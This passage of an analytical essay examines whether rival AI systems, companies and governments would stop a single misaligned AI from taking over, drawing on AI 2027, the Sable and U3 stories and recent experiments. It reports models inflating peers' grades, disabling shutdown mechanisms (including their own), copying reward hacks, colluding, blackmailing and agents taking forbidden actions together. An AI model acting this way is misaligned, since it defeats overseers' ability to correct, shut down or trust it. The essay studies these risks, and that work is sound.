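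Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people playing the game once. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. An earlier tournament, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), also found a distinct style for each developer. Anthropic's model went back to cooperating 65% of the time after successfully exploiting an opponent, while OpenAI's did so 32% of the time.

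The last round most resembles the commitment problem, because nobody can punish a betrayal in it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that models like Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may instead fail to reason backward from the end of the game. An AI looking for allies would need to know which explanation was right.

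A deal between AIs could also fail if a developer replaced one of them with a successor that behaves quite differently and never agreed to the deal. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. In AI 2027, Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing its own replacement.

Experiments on pricing bear on Drexler's claim that diversity disrupts collusion. Researchers simulate a market in which two AI sellers repeatedly set prices, and check whether they settle on high prices without an agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that using different models does not reliably prevent this. But sellers that keep prices high make money for the people who run them, while collusion in a takeover goes against those people's interests. A model might therefore readily collude on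 prices but refuse to collude in a takeover.

An AI might also join a misbehaving one by imitation, without any bargain. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents saw a shared record in which an earlier agent had cheated to pass an automated check. Nearly every agent copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. In networks of agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Bad behavior can evidently spread between AIs that have no plan or shared goal, though copying a shortcut on a task is very different from helping another company's model seize power.

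### Protecting a colleague or reporting it

Some experiments come closer to the stories by letting one AI affect whether another is shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from six developers ordinary office tasks that would lead to another agent's shutdown if done honestly. In one task, the model had to grade the agent's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to its shutdown. In another, the model had to clear a server that held the agent's weights. A record of past dealings gave the agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

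All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by giving it better grades than it deserved, turning off the shutdown mechanism or saving its weights. Rates of protection reached 99% for agents with a good record and were lower for uncooperative ones. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models learned about their relationship with the other agent from documents they read while working. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when another agent existed, but rarely did so alone.

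The researchers wondered whether they were seeing "something resembling AI solidarity", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*. They also suggested that the models might be generally reluctant to harm others. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, supports the second explanation. It found the same pattern in five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and trust score. It then tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI colleague, and the employee would be fired after a low grade. Across these four models, protection did not differ significantly between the AI and the person.

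A model that protects a human colleague as readily as an AI colleague isn't favoring AIs over people. That weakens the link to collusion, but an AI that inflates grades is a poor monitor whatever its motive. The dependence on trust scores suggests that a rival would be less protective of a system that had just sabotaged it, and that a front-runner could improve its chances by being a helpful colleague first.

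Models also differ greatly in whether they report wrongdoing. In one of the experiments in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a member that cheated, and then wrote a final report. Claude Opus reported the cheating at least 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 87%, while no other model did so in more than 20% of its reports. Agents that expected an auditor mentioned the cheating only slightly more often than those that did not (31% versus 29%).

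This favors having several developers. If a single company's models had run everything, the cheating might have been reported almost always or almost never, depending on the company. With models from several companies, it is more likely that at least one agent that sees the problem will report it. However, systems such as U3 and Agent-4 do most of their work inside their own companies, where other developers' agents may not see it.

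In 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes how they had set up an unauthorized message board and took forbidden actions to help one another. The incident happened in July, according to the title of a technical timeline cited in *The Troy Moment* (2026). It is evidence that agents can organize themselves without permission outside an experiment, but because only one company's agents were involved, it isn't evidence that they would do so with a competitor's agents.

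None of these experiments offered a model lasting power in exchange for betraying people, or gave it a partner that might betray it months later. Most models had no private goal to advance, and some may have guessed that they were in a test. The experiments mainly compared peers with good and bad records, or successful and failed attempts to cheat, so they provide little evidence about whether a model treats another developer's system as one of its own kind. Some current models protect other AIs without any bargain and some report them without any reward, so we can't simply assume that models will do one or the other.

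### Defenders with strong AI of their own

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin considers how much rival AIs could do if at least some of them stay on people's side. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

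He roughly estimates how much defenses could weaken the biological attack. Better air quality could reduce transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by one and a half. He thinks the combined factor of 18 would stop any existing airborne disease from spreading. Constant testing of the environment for new viruses would make a release hard to hide. He doesn't claim that people would survive such an attack unharmed, but a high chance that it would partly fail might deter an AI that was already in a comfortable position.

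Buterin is also optimistic about computer security. He expects defenders to win in the long run because developers could use AI to find a program's flaws before releasing it. To counter AI persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI that analyzes what they read. It could be slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them.

This defense depends on the follower being only slightly behind. In the worked example with a ceiling, a follower one month behind could plausibly play this part, but a follower four months behind could not when the gap is widest. Buterin accepts this, writing that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI technology to spread, and he considers a race to build one dominant American system a danger in itself. He also says his arguments are stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

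Vitalik Buterin's defenses work only if local authorities control physical security and are not puppets of the leading AI. That AI must also be unable to break into all their systems at once, or to control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* objects that the best AIs in the scenario have already formed a coalition. Those AIs would design the sensors and filters, and could do it badly or not at all.

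This is right about Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, but the case is different for the scenario's trailing American companies, whose systems never join the coalition. Buterin's argument works best as a question about those companies. But they would have needed to start building defenses well before 2030, and to find customers for them while Agent-5 was assuring the government that there was no threat.

### Governments that would sabotage a leader

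Governments can do things that neither companies nor most AI systems are allowed to do. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival close to dominance in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a state about to build superintelligence threatens the others because it may be able to dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if it loses control of the system.

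Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state tried to race ahead, the others could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centers. Because each state knows this, none should be expected to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

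The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. In the worked example of a four-month lead, the leader's advantage grows from fivefold to tenfold in about three months. Foreign intelligence services, judging models that the company had not released, would have roughly that long to notice that the leader was pulling unusually far ahead and to persuade a head of state to act.

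In AI 2027's slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40%. If a project has 12 months of work left, a 40% slower pace adds eight months. Even partial sabotage could therefore reverse a four-month lead if it began early enough. It would also help the saboteur's own AI project, which might be the more dangerous of the two.

Deterrence works on a government that knows it is bidding for dominance, but the leader in a takeover story is a misaligned system whose developer doesn't know what it is planning. Fear of sabotage might still help by making governments less willing to race, but it also gives the AI another reason to hide. Once copies of the AI are running in many countries, as U3's and Agent-4's are, there is no single data center to destroy. A state ready to attack on suspicion is also easier to manipulate, and U3 starts a war by giving two such states false evidence.

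### Companies that test each other's models

Without resorting to sabotage, a competitor can look for problems in a rival's models and publish them, and AI companies have started to do this. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including its own, in simulated workplaces where they could send emails and read sensitive data. Rogelberg reports that models from multiple developers sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked information to competitors, despite explicit instructions not to. Anthropic had not seen its Claude models do this in real use.

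That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests than it would have liked, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on many of the tests. Anthropic had a commercial motive to find fault with a competitor, so its favorable findings about o3 make its criticisms easier to believe.

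Both exercises covered models that outsiders could already use, but U3 and Agent-4 are internal systems. A rival company could run every test it had on U2.5, OpenEye's public model, and learn little about U3. Access would have to come from the developer or from a government that can demand it, as when the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other. At present a competitor would have to rely on leaks, staff who change jobs, or signs of the system's activity in the outside world.

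### An accusation from a competitor

Officials in Clymer's story ignore Claudius because its developer stands to gain from the accusation, which is a sensible reason for doubt. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a leading model is misaligned, and a competitor would accuse a misaligned model 90% of the time and a safe one 60% of the time. Its accusation should then raise their estimate only to about 14%. If the competitor would accuse a safe model only 5% of the time, the same accusation should raise it to 67%.

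A company with a record of reporting fairly on its competitors and unflatteringly on itself is more like the second accuser. Such a record takes years to build, and one self-serving report could ruin it. If the competitor's AI makes the accusation, officials may also trust it no more than the AI it accuses. Safer-4 has this problem in AI 2027, even though it is right about DeepCent-2.

Evidence that others can check depends less on the accuser's reputation. Potter and colleagues published their code, and about a week after announcing the research, Berkeley RDI said that others had already replicated the results. An accused company cannot easily dismiss a finding that anybody can quickly reproduce. But the results can change if the developer changes the model. In the later replication, the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original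 researchers also got different results when they reran their own unchanged tests. Nobody outside Google could tell why, though the replication suggests that the company may have updated the model. A company in OpenEye's position could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had fixed the problem, and its accusers would have to gather new evidence.

Interpreting the evidence also takes longer than confirming it. The comparison with human employees changed what the protective behavior seemed to mean, but it appeared at least three months after the first announcement. Officials deciding whether to shut down their country's best model would want to know what such behavior meant, and a leader four months ahead might act before they found out.

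## Whether these stories bring back the lone agent

A rival that can't persuade officials in time has little effect on a takeover. If every rival fails this way, the story ends much like the paperclip example. The table compares how close each scenario comes to this, with AI 2027's two endings on separate rows.

| Story | Front-runner's lead | What the rivals do | What removes or absorbs them | AI agents left |
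|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3 | Four months over two American companies, seven over a Chinese one | One accuses U3, some keep it out of their data centers, and all of them make OpenEye and U3 hurry | Imitations of their models, a war and a plague; theft gives rival states copies of U3 | One, if the copies stay united |
| Sable | Not stated, though the plot seems to need more than five months | They push Galvanic to take risks, then alarm Sable by training models of their own | Sabotage, then a pandemic that takes their chips | One |
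| AI 2027, race ending | Two to three months over DeepCent, about six over the American companies | DeepCent-2 sees through Agent-5 and makes a deal with it | A joint successor replaces both systems, and the American companies drop out of the story | One |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Lost during the safety work, then regained | DeepCent-2 bargains with Safer-4 | The government merges the American companies into OpenBrain; nothing removes DeepCent-2 | Probably two, under an enforcer |
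| Veld's 2026 scenario | One month over two American companies, more than six over DeepCent | Elara-3 exposes Agent-4, and DeepCent's Deep-1 takes it in | A merger and a forced sale leave one American project | Three, under an enforcer |

### How the stories do on the three conditions

The paperclip maximizer meets all three conditions of the lone-agent picture throughout: it has one set of goals, no other AI affects it, and its abilities determine the outcome. None of the five endings in the table meets all three.

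Sable comes closest to being a lone agent. It keeps one set of goals throughout, and no other AI fights it or negotiates with it. But other companies' projects change its plans by leading it to make the virus. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that Sable's abilities determine the outcome. That is nearly true of the plot, but the outcome also depends on nobody repeating Galvanic's overnight run in the five months before the sabotage begins.

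The U3 story partly brings back the lone agent. U3's rivals affect what it does and when, but not who wins. It counts as one system only if its copies in Moscow and Beijing stay loyal. Its success owes much to its abilities, but also to a company that would not stop for six months and to officials who dismissed a correct accusation.

In AI 2027's race ending, at least two agents remain until 2029, and Agent-5 must give up part of what it wants in order to get rid of the other one. The condition about abilities fails much earlier, when a committee votes 6–4. The slowdown ending and Veld's scenario fail all three conditions, even at the end. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 is the first superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, but by December it settles for a quarter of space.

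The timing also matters, because Bostrom's machine is alone when the example begins, whereas U3, Sable and Consensus-1 are alone only when their stories end. For a period before that, other systems could still have caused problems for them or their predecessors.

### Rivals as a reason to hurry

One reading is that the stories restore the old picture and add a deadline. Max Harms sees AI 2027 this way.

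Removing the rivals from each plot is a fair test of this reading. U3, Agent-5 and Sable would probably still win, and Sable might not need a pandemic to do it. The reading is therefore right about who rules the world afterward.

The lone-agent picture is less useful for judging how many people would die. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), a mostly friendly review of the book about Sable, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggests that a wildly superintelligent AI would probably kill fewer people in a takeover than one barely able to take over. The weaker system might have to kill people to take what they have, even if it would rather not.

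U3 fits this well. If it could have waited for governments to hand it power, most people might still be alive, though under its rule.

The lone-agent reading also fails for the endings in which people survive. Without DeepCent, Safer-4 would have no misaligned superintelligence to bargain with, and people would not lose part of space to that system. In Veld's scenario, if Elaris did not exist, the government would have no comparable model to examine or replace Agent-4.

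### One agent as the result of events

On a more generous reading, the stories derive the lone agent rather than assume it. They start with several developers and describe events that leave one system, so a reader who doubts the ending can dispute a particular step. Some of the steps are plausible. If a rival state runs a stolen copy of the leading developer's model, both may well be running the same agent. Two AIs that can build a joint successor could become one system without a war.

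Every story that ends with a single agent fails to explain what happened to some of that agent's rivals. These rivals are the systems that kept U3 out of their data centers, the military laboratories that Sable could not reach, and the American companies in AI 2027's race ending. They are also the rivals best placed to resist, because they have secure networks or many chips. If even one capable system remained, there would no longer be a single agent, so a derivation of that outcome has to account for every rival.

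The length of the lead is also an assumption in these stories, and it strongly affects the outcome. In the worked example with a ceiling, a four-month lead briefly became a very large advantage, while a one-month lead never did. The stories therefore show only that one system could plausibly end up alone if it has a lead of several months and the intelligence explosion is steep enough.

AI 2027 deserves some extra weight because its authors did not plan the race ending in advance, and that ending still produced a single agent. However, the agent emerges through a bargain, which is not the mechanism in Bostrom's book.

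### Several misaligned AIs instead of one

*Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the many ways the future could go "all lead to the same place" once a story like Sable's begins. If several misaligned AIs are as dangerous as one, their argument doesn't need to show that only one will be left.

The race ending supports the argument that having several AI systems would not protect people, since DeepCent-2's survival until 2029 does not help them. But the argument holds only if every capable system is misaligned and these systems prefer dealing with each other to dealing with us. The evidence on the second condition is mixed, as current models sometimes protect and sometimes report one another.

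The first requirement is harder to meet when there are more developers. Suppose that each of three companies has a one in five chance of building an aligned system, and that their results are independent:

- All three systems are aligned 0.8% of the time.
- All three are misaligned 51% of the time.
- The other 48% of the time, there is a mixture, as in Veld's scenario.

A single company would have a 20% chance of building an aligned system and an 80% chance of building a misaligned one. With three companies, almost certainly not every system would be safe, but people would be much less likely to face the danger without any AI on their side. The number of agents matters a great deal in the mixed cases, where some systems are aligned and others are not. Because companies copy one another's methods, they would probably succeed or fail together more often than by chance, making mixed cases rarer.

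The number of developers also affects policy. In his review of the book, William MacAskill objects to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, partly because a badly run one could stop the leading developers while others caught up. If development then resumed before anybody had solved alignment, more developers would be in the race. Someone who thinks several misaligned AIs are no worse than one should worry about this less than he does, although each extra company adds to the chance that somebody builds the first misaligned AI.

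### The objection that there will be no single "it"

According to Harms, the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI on LessWrong, doubts that such a system will exist. In the discussion where Clara Collier answered Harms, Barnett argued that waves of AI systems would gradually assume more control, without any one of them playing a critical role.

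Barnett compares this to genetic engineering. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually be smarter, stronger and healthier than everyone else, but there would be no single day when somebody built "the superhuman". He thinks the engineered people could stage a coup at some point, but would more likely rise through companies and governments in the ordinary way. He concludes that no single AI release needs to be perfectly aligned, because developers can see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. His example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users. Later models mostly did not have its faults.

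This is a bigger change than any Veld made. His scenario has more competitors than AI 2027, but readers can still name the system that starts the trouble.

Another participant replied that the argument is about a "sufficiently critical try", meaning an AI powerful enough that people lose control of the world if they have failed to align it. The participant accepted that Barnett's conclusion follows if no such AI ever comes, but argued that if one does, people have to align it on the first try, however gradual the progress before it.

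In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI describes a ruler who feels safe from his general because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and loyalty tests before that day may not show what the general will do after it. Harms uses the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People have already learned a lot from flying spacecraft that would help, but they would get only one real attempt to deflect the asteroid, because a miss would kill everybody.

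The analogy of the general is a good answer to anyone who thinks that slow growth is enough by itself, but a weaker one when there are many AIs. Whether a coup succeeds also depends on the palace guard and the other generals, and if they gain soldiers as fast as he does, he may never be strong enough to succeed. Collier makes a similar point when she calls taking over the world "a two-place function", meaning that it depends on the AI's surroundings as well as on the AI.

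A critical test can also involve several systems. If ten AIs run most of the economy, the test comes on the first day they could cut people out by acting together. No company would be releasing anything that day, so nobody would know to prepare for it. One participant warned that the point of no return could come long before the takeover, with no clear alarm. As an example, the participant noted that a large share of stock market value had come to depend on AI within about five years, and that people were already using this to argue against stopping.

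The danger therefore remains in Barnett's picture, even without a lone agent. People would have to keep a population of systems from becoming able to manage without humans, rather than align one system before its release.

### A world that earlier AI has already changed

Shlegeris calls the book's takeover story "solid" but rejects the book's thesis. He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with present techniques, in a world like today's, would lead to disaster. He sees two ways to argue from there that superintelligence will lead to disaster. One is that it will arrive in a world much like the present one. The other is that the result will be the same even if it arrives after years of living with powerful AI. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second argument and say almost nothing in its defense.

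Shlegeris expects researchers to have much more powerful AI before superintelligence arrives, and to be much more used to systems doing unintended things with noticeably bad consequences. He thinks this period will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

This matters for the lone agent because an earlier generation of AI is a set of other AIs. Sable escapes into a world where no capable system is watching for it. In AI 2027 and in Veld's scenario, other AI systems help expose Agent-4. Shlegeris's complaint therefore applies much more strongly to the Sable story than to the other two. He also notes that Sable's world is unprepared partly because Galvanic scales up Sable's thinking enormously in one step. A real company would probably do this gradually, for practical reasons, but he doubts that a gradual increase would have helped much if the company was as careless as he expects.

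MacAskill objects to the same gap and describes how people might use the time. They would first align or control an AI somewhat below human level, then use it to help align a human-level AI, and then use both to help align something stronger. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, giving a range of 1% to 40%, and puts his own estimate at the lower end.

Some of his optimism comes from his view of how fast AI will improve. In a comment on Bensinger's reply, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. At that pace, a four-month lead is worth 12 to 20 months of ordinary progress. He gives much larger intelligence explosions perhaps a 10% to 20% chance. If a year brought ten years of progress, the same lead would be worth 40 months, and the front-runner would look much more like U3.

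Bensinger doubts that the earlier AIs could do what MacAskill wants from them. He argues that an AI too weak to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably too weak to solve alignment, and that one that does notice may not want to help. He says that hopes of good AIs restraining bad ones "always exist in stories about the future, never in observable phenomena". This is an odd complaint from a defender of the Sable story, which is also about the future, but it was reasonable in 2025. It is slightly less reasonable now that experiments have found some models reporting teammates that cheat, though that is still far from aligning a successor.

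Bensinger also points out that supporters of gradual progress have been less sure of it than they may sound. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who probably did the most to popularize the gradual view, gave a 30% chance to a sudden takeoff. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he later did.

Even gradual progress may not leave much time. At the rate METR reports, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so researchers could spend a year learning to supervise one generation of AI and then find that the models they need to supervise are completely different. The changed world Shlegeris describes is probably coming, and is partly here already, but it may not last long enough for people to learn all they need from it.

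He also complains, in a passage collected in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, that the people he debates "constantly vacillate" between saying that something is true and saying that it would be true even if AI improved gradually. Those claims need separate defenses, and a story with a sudden jump, like Sable's, supports only the first.

### What one plausible path can show

Shlegeris can accept the story and reject the thesis because the two involve very different claims. One plausible path to an outcome shows that the outcome is possible, which is enough to refute someone who says that competition between companies makes a takeover by one system impossible. It does not show that the outcome is likely, and it cannot show that every path leads there, which is the claim in the book's title.

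Barnett is unsure that scenarios are a good way to settle such disagreements. He sees the future as a cloud of possibilities that gets harder to map further ahead, and worries that a detailed scenario gives a false impression of confidence in one model. Detail does have this effect, because each new detail makes a story easier to picture but lowers the chance that events will match it exactly.

A small calculation shows what a story leaves open. Suppose that a lone-agent takeover needs three things, with these invented probabilities:

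- The leading system is misaligned and nobody finds out in time (40%).
- It pulls far ahead of every other system (30%).
- The rivals fail to stop it (50%).

If the three are unrelated, the chance that all of them happen is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%.

The steps in such a story are probably related, because a system that is far ahead is harder to inspect and harder to stop. If there is a 30% chance that one system gets far ahead, a 60% chance that such a system is misaligned without anyone finding out, and a 90% chance that its rivals then fail to stop it, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 16%. The overall chance of each step can still be the same as in a calculation that treats the steps as unrelated.

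The connection could also work the other way. If governments sabotage any company that gets far ahead, the rivals might fail only 20% of the time in those cases. With misalignment back at 40%, the result is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 2.4%. The original three percentages are compatible with any answer from zero to 30%, so a reader who agrees with an author about how likely each step is, taken separately, may still disagree widely about how likely the ending is.

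There may also be other paths to the same outcome. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a critic who puts the risk at 10% to 20%. The critic argues that the risk is much lower if things differ from the book's account in any one of several ways. Mowshowitz thinks this treats one dangerous chain of events as the only one, so that breaking a link seems to remove the danger.

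Suppose there are five routes to a takeover, each with a 6% chance, and at most one can happen. The total risk is 30%. Closing one route lowers it to 24% at best, because an AI blocked from one route may try another. A reliable method for detecting hidden goals might close all five, so it would be far more valuable than a defense against any single route.

The other routes strengthen the case for a takeover more than the case for a lone agent. If two of the five routes end with a single system, the chance of a takeover is 30%, and the chance of a takeover that leaves a lone agent is only 12%. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend their conclusion by pointing to the other routes, but the more they rely on routes with many AIs, the less their conclusion supports the old picture of a lone agent.

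Optimistic views also depend on several claims all being true. Bensinger lists five that he thought MacAskill's position required, including that alignment is fairly easy, that there will be enough time, and that even the less careful companies will be competent. He doubts that anyone could be more than 90% confident in all five together. If the claims were independent, 90% confidence in the whole set would require about 98% confidence in each. Bensinger doesn't rest his case on the length of the list, since people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. MacAskill replied that he didn't hold several of the views on the list.

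Counting endings is no better a guide to likelihood. Three of the five in the table leave one agent, but their authors chose them. They are also not independent, because two are alternative endings to AI 2027 and Veld's scenario is a variation on it.
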